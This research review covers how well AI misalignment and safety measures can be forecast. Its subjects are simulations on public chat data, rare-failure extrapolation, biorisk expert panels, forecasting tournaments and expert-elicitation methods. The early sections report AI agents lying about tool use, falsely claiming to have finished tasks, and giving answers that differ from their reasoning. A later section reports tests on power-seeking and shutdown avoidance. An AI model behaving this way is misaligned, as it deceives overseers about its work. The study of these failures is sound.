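*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how good such forecasts would be. Sheahan and Carroll both work at OpenAI and took part in the main study. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Five newer OpenAI models wrote a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll graded the replies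 in 19 categories and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Ranking the five models within each category removes the advantage of knowing which failures are common. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so old public conversations contain some information about which model fails more often. In a similar test with three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time.

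Forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably explain most of that difference, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The weaker forecasts are unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

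Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge misaligned behaviour. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. In that failure, the model's answer differs from its reasoning, so a grader that sees only the answer has less evidence.

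Public failure rates might help outside forecasters more than public conversations do. Anyone who knew GPT-5.2's real rates could have forecast GPT-5.4's by assuming no change, and would have been off by a factor of 1.8 on average. This method works only for failures the developer already tracks, and only if the developer reports the rates honestly.

WildChat can also be used to test models from other companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Neither ranking is based on failure rates from real use, so the agreement doesn't show that either is a good forecast. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly reflect ordinary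 failures, such as hallucinations.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

The failures that worry safety researchers most may be too rare for any of these simulations to measure. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

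Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures after release from small tests in which those failures don't occur. A prompt that doesn't produce a harmful answer in a test may still have a small chance, p, of producing one, and they based their predictions on this chance. For some behaviours, they could calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. For others, they had to estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt.

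Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, the score −ln(−ln Q(n)) often rises linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n.

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt has a p of about 0.04 percent, more than 400 times that of the riskiest prompt in the test of 1,000.

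Many small chances also add up. The probability of at least one harmful answer from n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is about 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making it. They used up to 1,000 of these as the test and up to 90,000 others in place of real use. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous kind of error here, occurred 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

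The average error across these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them missed by less than a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. With only ten points to fit, one or two unusual prompts can greatly change the slope of the fitted line.

The method was more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In one test, a model with different system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives it) answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad answer were off by about 15 percent on average. A developer would need a forecast when no system prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.9 for the simpler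 method.

The forecasts were also somewhat useful for choosing between models. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous prompt on a fixed budget, one that could write many prompts or a better one that could write fewer. The forecasts were correct in 63 percent of 223 cases, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, their accuracy rose to 79 percent.

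These tests don't include real users. The small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, whereas attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and the tests don't measure how well the method works in that case. In most of the tests about substances, an answer counted as harmful only if it was a particular sentence or contained a particular keyword, because checking for every possible harmful answer was impractical. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extrapolate over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as any forecast that Jones and colleagues checked.

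## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Simulation and extrapolation both need test results from the model being forecast. For systems that don't exist yet, or harm that depends on how people use AI, researchers mostly have to ask people for forecasts. A panel collects numerical forecasts from chosen specialists, while a tournament also scores the participants and usually rewards the most accurate. Many of these studies include superforecasters, who are generalists who did well in earlier tournaments, often on geopolitics. Panels have rarely forecast the effect of a safety technique. Most of the forecasts that can be compared with outcomes so far are about AI capabilities or steps towards harm.

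### A robustness question from 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Three measured capability in competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and video recognition. The fourth measured robustness, or how often an image classifier still gives the right label after an attacker has altered the picture to fool it. A higher score means a better defence, so this was close to a forecast of how well safety techniques would work, though Steinhardt didn't ask which technique would do best.

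Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compared forecasts from between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind with the first results. The average payout was about $20 per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Result minus forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
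| Robustness to attack | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, since capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. He may be right, but one benchmark over one year is weak evidence. The forecasters did fairly well on robustness. The result was near the edge of their range but still plausible by their own probabilities, while the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90 percent intervals. However, slow-moving scores are easier to forecast, and a forecast of "no change" might have done as well.

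Steinhardt's review of the second year, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), gives results only for MATH and MMLU, so his reviews score the robustness question just once. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, whereas the original forecasters had expected a little over 50 percent by 2025.

Forecasts of capability benchmarks have since been closer to the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom were early in their AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and 7 points too high on a coding benchmark. None of the questions were about robustness or any other safety technique.

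### What experts expected safeguards to achieve

The panel forecast that comes closest to predicting the effect of a safety technique is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3 percent, and it rose to 1.25 percent when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

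Next, the experts assumed that AI companies would keep the weights of their best models private and guard the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and that the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The median forecast fell to 0.4 percent. AI had added 0.95 percentage points of risk, and 0.10 of those remained with the safeguards, so the experts in effect forecast that the measures together would remove about 89 percent of the added risk. That figure is calculated from medians and may not match any single expert's view. Part of the reduction also comes from screening DNA orders, which isn't an AI safety technique.

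*Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is much more cautious than the experts' 89 percent figure. It warns that how well any one measure works may depend on the model and on how the public gets access to it, and that many measures need more research.

Some of the assumptions behind the forecast have since been tested. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The institute had asked about this test because experts linked it to danger. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5 percent if AI passed it.

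In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses out of language models despite the safeguards. This is a bad sign for the safeguards of the time, but it doesn't test the experts' forecast, because the experts were asked to assume protection against jailbreaks and the study's figure is based on self-reports, not a measured reduction in risk.

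The 0.4 percent forecast itself can't be checked. The year 2028 will happen only once, either with the safeguards or without them, and it will probably pass without an epidemic whichever forecast is right. If the safeguards were in place every year and no epidemic ever came, each year would favour an annual risk of 0.4 percent over one of 1.25 percent by a factor of 0.996/0.9875, or about 1.009. It would take roughly 350 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

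### Forecasts for the wet-lab trial

A step on the way to an epidemic is easier to measure than the epidemic itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for tests of AI's contribution with clear controls and realistic conditions, and the non-profit Active Site ran one in the summer of 2025. In the study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. These tasks modelled how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models.

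The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore tests forecasts of harm, or at least of a skill that could lead to harm, rather than forecasts of how well any safety technique works.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's forecasts of how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the month the trial ended, so these are probably best treated as forecasts made without knowledge of the results.

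| Median forecast | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 | 27 |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Result | 6.6 (5 of 76) | 5.2 (4 of 77) |

For the group with AI, the median forecast was about five times the result. The trial's planners were even further off. Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, however, so the results are weaker evidence against the forecasts than these gaps suggest. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the AI group runs from 2 to 13 percent, which excludes the panel's 27 percent and the superforecasters' 16 percent. For the internet-only group it runs from 3 to 14 percent, so the panel's forecast of 12 percent could have been right.

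The trial was an even weaker test of how much AI helps. The panel's medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. The observed ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast effect. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks pooled, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with an upper limit of 2.62. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices with AI would succeed. They probably also overestimated AI's help, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

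Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, and virologists were furthest off. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and all 77 people were forecasting a single experiment. The virologists may have given high numbers because they found it hard to imagine being a beginner. Parry and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

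Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They also agreed with each other more than before, but this cannot be attributed entirely to the trial because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

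These answers make the conditional forecasts from the safeguards study look doubtful. Experts in that study said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had already done so when the trial's forecasters were first surveyed, yet their median was 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The two panels had different members, and some of the later group may not have known about the test. Still, people may be poor at predicting what they will believe after an event, and the forecast for safeguards is also conditional.

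The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. This range measures how closely the forecasters agreed, not how much the result is likely to vary. With 77 participants, the result would fall inside it only if exactly five succeeded, which would happen about 18 percent of the time even if the true rate were 7 percent. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

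Experts sometimes underestimate what AI can do in biology. They expected AI to pass the troubleshooting test years later than it did. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave a median 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. In Zhang, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. People seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much that ability would help beginners do laboratory work. A question about "AI uplift in biology" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which of these measurements its resolution rule named.

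The overestimate matters indirectly for safeguards. Filtering a model's answers can only prevent the harm those answers would have caused, so anyone who overestimates the danger will also overestimate the absolute benefit of a safeguard, even if they judge its effectiveness correctly. If the panel's medians had been right, a perfect filter would have cut the AI group's success rate from 27 to 12 percent. In the actual trial, there was no measurable gain for a filter to remove.

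### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century, and participants could try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them.

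Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, they gave 2.3 and 8.6 percent. The superforecasters may have erred partly because they missed recent news. Steinhardt noticed that their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark didn't account for a July 2022 result that had just raised the best score from 7 to 50 percent.

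Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts both here and in the wet-lab study. This made them less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks but more accurate on how novices would perform in a laboratory. With so few independent topics, it is hard to say whether superforecasters have better judgement about some subjects or just tend to expect less to happen, and so are more accurate when that is the outcome.

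Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants didn't beat either of two simple baselines, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" baseline, and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

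That result is discouraging, but the questions favoured the baselines. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For a similar reason, "no change" was also hard to beat in OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates. A new safety technique may have no trend to extend, so a panel could be more useful there, though it could also do worse because it would have less evidence.

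The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their beliefs about the risk of disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If the calculation included all 169 people, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of zero would be about ±0.15, so a strong relationship in these data is unlikely. Noise could still obscure a moderate one, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy imprecisely. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3, for instance, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which shrinks correlations further. Some link between skill and beliefs is therefore possible, but the data give no basis for choosing whose view of 2100 to trust.

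### Can anyone validate a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They reposted the essay in 2026 because they thought the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

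A forecaster can estimate a risk from a reference class, a set of similar past events, as a car insurer does with similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think the candidates for human extinction from AI, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, are useless for predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they point out that people give the resulting number the authority of a measured risk when it may be only a guess.

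Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on the view that a government owes people a justification they could reasonably accept when it imposes burdens on them, for example by restricting the open release of AI models. In their view, an unexplained probability doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to these forecasts as academic work, and say they may help companies and other private decision-makers.

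Some people who take long-run forecasting seriously worry that its accuracy is hard to check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a LessWrong post, calls for conclusive evidence that long-term forecasts are accurate before anyone bases policy recommendations on them.

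Forecasts on shorter questions can be scored, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute this. They say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. But the tournament failed to support the claim that a good record on shorter questions is a reason to trust someone about longer ones. Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts wouldn't have been enough, since it would only have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, and they could all be wrong.

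The critics seem right that nobody has validated these probabilities, but it's less clear that policymakers can do without them. A government that decides to do nothing about a risk is also relying on an unvalidated judgement of how likely it is. The criticism applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.01 percent and one of 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government can give qualitative reasons, which citizens can examine, without pretending to have measured anything.

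Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not apply to most forecasts about safety techniques. Someone who predicts how many attacks a new filter will block can look at earlier filters, and a team can run the test within weeks. For the biorisk safeguards study's figure of 0.3 percent, however, past epidemics and laboratory accidents provide only some reference class. None involved an AI that half of all non-experts could use to make a virus, or safeguards on such an AI. The study's estimate of what the safeguards would achieve therefore depends on judgement in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

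### Questions about techniques in 2026

Panels in 2026 still seem to ask mainly about capabilities and harm. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has nine forecasts that its publishers will grade next year. One forecast filed under safety is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, but it doesn't specify a defence or how often that defence should work. No panel appears to have published a forecast for a named safety technique in 2026 and then scored it.

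Active Site's wet-lab study could have tested forecasts of a safeguard's effect by adding a third group whose language models had their safety classifiers switched on and asking the same 77 people to forecast the difference. But so few participants succeeded that the trial would have needed to be far larger, with about 870 people in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that classifiers halved a success rate of 5.2 percent. Computer-based tasks would suit such a question better, because AI helps novices enough on them that a much smaller study could show whether a safeguard removes that help.

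## Methods of expert elicitation and their record in other sciences

Most of the AI panels combined forecasts by taking the median, which counts every member equally. Researchers in other fields have spent much longer asking experts about things they can't yet measure, such as volcanic eruptions or the spread of invasive fish, and some test the experts first. Expert elicitation means obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists in a structured way. A well-documented version is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s.

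### How Cooke's model weights experts

The analyst asks experts two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones that matter and that existing data can't answer. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or will learn them later, and the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert gives three quantiles, the values they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

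Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe the two scores that each expert receives. Statistical accuracy measures how well the answers to the seed questions fit those four probabilities. The analyst calculates

D = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the probability of a range, and s is the share of the true answers that fell in it. Empty ranges add nothing. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, which comes roughly from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that the expert's probabilities are hard to believe.

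Informativeness rewards experts for narrowing down the answer. For each question it is

I = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the whole scale that a range covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the scale gets zero.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their scores for statistical accuracy and informativeness. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best. Statistical accuracy often differs between experts by several orders of magnitude, while informativeness differs much less, so an expert can't get a high weight just by being confident.

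### Two experts and five seed questions

For each seed question in this invented example, experts estimate the percentage by which a safety technique reduced a model's failures in an unpublished experiment. The experts' columns show the three quantiles each expert gave.

| Technique | Measured cut (%) | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2, 15, 50 | 20, 30, 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 5, 30, 70 | 30, 40, 50 |
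| 3 | 5 | 1, 20, 60 | 15, 25, 35 |
| 4 | 48 | 10, 40, 80 | 25, 35, 45 |
| 5 | 22 | 2, 20, 55 | 10, 20, 30 |

All five results fall between A's lowest and highest quantiles, two below the median and three above it, so D is 10 × [0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45)], or 1.25. For B, two results are below the lowest quantile and one is above the highest, so D is 7.85. The informativeness scores use a scale from 0 to 100 for every question to keep the arithmetic short.

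| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 83% |
| B | 0.049 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 17% |

Suppose the target question asks by what percentage a new technique cuts failures. A's quantiles are 5, 25 and 60 percent, and B's are 30, 40 and 50 percent. If probability is spread evenly between quantiles, A's answers imply a 44 percent chance that the technique cuts failures by at least 30 percent, and B's imply a 95 percent chance. Equal weights give 69 percent, and performance weights give 53 percent. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B and leave A's 44 percent.

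Five seed questions are too few for a real study. Suppose an expert's 90 percent intervals contain the truth only half the time, and the analyst rejects anyone with three or more misses out of five. The analyst would reject this expert only half the time. With ten questions and a cutoff of four or more misses, the chance of rejection rises to 83 percent, and the analyst would still reject a well-calibrated expert only about 1 percent of the time. These figures assume the questions are independent.

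The analyst has to average the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. If one expert is almost sure that a technique cuts failures by 0 to 10 percent and another is almost sure of 80 to 90 percent, averaging their quantiles gives 40 to 50 percent, which neither believes. Averaging their probabilities gives each expert's range about half the probability. Colson and Cooke report that the quantile method failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5 percent level in 18 of 33 studies.

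### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 studies run between 2006 and 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason to test them. It's less clear how to use the scores. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, but only when the same seed questions both set the weights and judged the result.

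A fair test of performance weights would use the target questions, but researchers rarely learn the answers to those. They use cross-validation instead, setting the weights on some seed questions and testing them on the rest. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

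Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them, and he gave the example of a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of a tail falls to 0.32. The analyst then tests that forecast on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head causes the same error in reverse. The bias shrinks when the experts differ a lot in quality, because one question then affects the weights less.

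Colson and Cooke split each study's seed questions in every possible way that used about 80 percent to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Their average advantage was a factor of 1.44, down from 3.36 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

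That advantage came entirely from informativeness. On questions that weren't used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of accuracy small, given how widely accuracy scores vary between experts. But equal weights could be the better choice for a safety team that mainly needs an interval containing the true failure rate.

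Performance weights may also improve single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution gave a 58 percent improvement, apparently over a plain average of the experts' medians. Taking the median of the equally weighted distribution gave a 29 percent improvement, so half of the gain did not require scoring the experts.

Performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights in one study and more than seven times as well in another. They tended to do better when the panel's best expert was statistically accurate (a rank correlation of 0.50), while the number of experts or seed questions made no clear difference. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. The evidence seems to offer modest support for performance weights when a panel has ten or more good seed questions and at least one well-calibrated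 member. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A panel without the time for it can still average its members' distributions with equal weights.

### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

Behavioural scientists have a more direct record of forecasting how well treatments will work. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The 18 treatments differed mainly in one paragraph of the instructions, which offered, for example, a bonus or a comparison with other people. The team showed 208 academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the other 15. The experiment had finished, but the team didn't look at the full results until it had the forecasts, so the forecasts were outcome-blinded.

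The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, though with only 15 treatments the 95 percent interval runs from 0.43 to 0.92. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts.

A single expert missed by 169 points on average, out of a typical score of about 1,900. The error fell to 114 points for the average of five experts, 99 for twenty and 93 for all 208. A simple formula explains why the gains run out so soon:

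error of an average of N forecasts ≈ √(S² + V²/N)

S is the error that all the experts share, and V is the part that varies from one expert to another. If S is 93, the error for one expert implies that V is 141. The formula then predicts errors of 112 for five experts and 98 for twenty, close to the measured values, although it strictly applies to root-mean-square errors and these are average absolute errors. Adding experts can't reduce S, so if everyone on a safety panel wrongly believes that a technique will generalise to new attacks, enlarging the panel won't correct that error.

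Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Experts who were highly cited or had worked on a treatment's topic were no more accurate than others, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. But a forecaster's accuracy on one treatment predicted their accuracy on others, especially among non-experts, which supports Cooke's idea of testing people instead of relying on their reputations.

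Experts were better than online workers at predicting the size of the scores, but not at ranking the treatments. The rank correlation with the results was 0.95 for the online workers' average forecast and 0.83 for the experts'. A team that only wants to know which technique to try first may therefore not need specialists, at least for treatments as easy to understand as these. This may not apply to new AI training methods, because few people outside AI would understand a description of one.

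Later collections cover many more experiments. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their average forecast was quite predictive of the results. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected these forecasts, recommends averaging the forecasts of even a small group, shrinking that average towards a realistic benchmark and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record.

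In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Toussaert and Imai collected 104 papers that report forecasts of research results. For 34 studies they also had each person's forecasts, and in preliminary results from these, the correlation between average forecasts and measured effects was 0.28, much lower than DellaVigna and Pope's 0.77. But the key-pressing forecasters compared similar treatments on one scale and had seen three results, whereas the 34 studies covered unrelated questions on different scales. Most of the gain from averaging again came from about the first five forecasters.

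Some of the apparent optimism may come from how researchers choose what to have forecast. Evans and colleagues found that many teams collected forecasts after seeing their own results, and they suspect that teams do this more often when a treatment has failed. Any positive forecast for a treatment with no effect is too high, so choosing failed treatments would make forecasters look more optimistic. The same caution applies to *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, in which forecasters were too optimistic about a trial that found no effect. The paper contains a better reason to worry about experts, since those who called themselves experts in the area were particularly slow to accept new information that the treatment was ineffective.

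Experts don't always overestimate effects. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists predicted that people would try to return 69 percent of them, whether they held no money, $13 or $94. The real figures were 39, 57 and 66 percent. The economists were nearly right about the fullest wallets but didn't predict that people would be more likely to return wallets with more money.

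### Megastudies, medicine and simulated participants

A megastudy tests many treatments at once on the same population and with the same outcome, so it is a good test of whether anyone can predict which will work best. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programmes meant to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, but independent judges failed to predict which would work best.

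In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 oncologists for the probability that each of five cancer trials in their own specialty would meet its main goal. The average Brier score was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Pooling the forecasts brought the score to about 0.25. The result suggests that clinical expertise alone doesn't produce good probabilities, though five trials per doctor are too few to identify the good forecasters.

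In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 86 teams of social scientists submitted monthly forecasts of trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models. The teams forecast trends rather than the effects of treatments, so this result is weaker evidence about the skill a safety team needs.

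Language models are now a cheap alternative to a panel of experts. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used GPT-4's simulated answers to predict the results of survey experiments with 119,330 real participants. In an earlier version, Hewitt and colleagues reported that these predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. But GPT-4 was imitating people, and its training data contains many of their opinions. A safety technique changes a model, not people, so these results are little evidence that GPT-4 could forecast how well the technique will work.

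### What a panel on safety techniques would need

A seed question should test the same judgement as the target question. One for a safety panel might read:

"Model X gives sycophantic answers to 24 percent of these 500 questions. A team then trained it on 2,000 examples using version 2 of method M, in three separate runs. What percentage of its answers to the same questions did grader G mark as sycophantic, averaged over the three runs? Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles."

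The experts would also see the training examples and a description of the method. The analyst would keep the result secret until everyone had answered. A question about the score reported in a well-known paper would mostly test memory, though it would be much easier to write. Seed questions should also include techniques that failed. Otherwise, the panel could score well just by being optimistic.

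AI safety researchers can often train and test a model within weeks, whereas a volcanologist using Cooke's model may wait decades for the answer to a target question. Analysts in AI safety could therefore check the weights given to experts against the answers to the target questions, which Colson and Cooke say is seldom possible. Laboratories also have unpublished results that would make good seed questions, if they were willing to share them with analysts.

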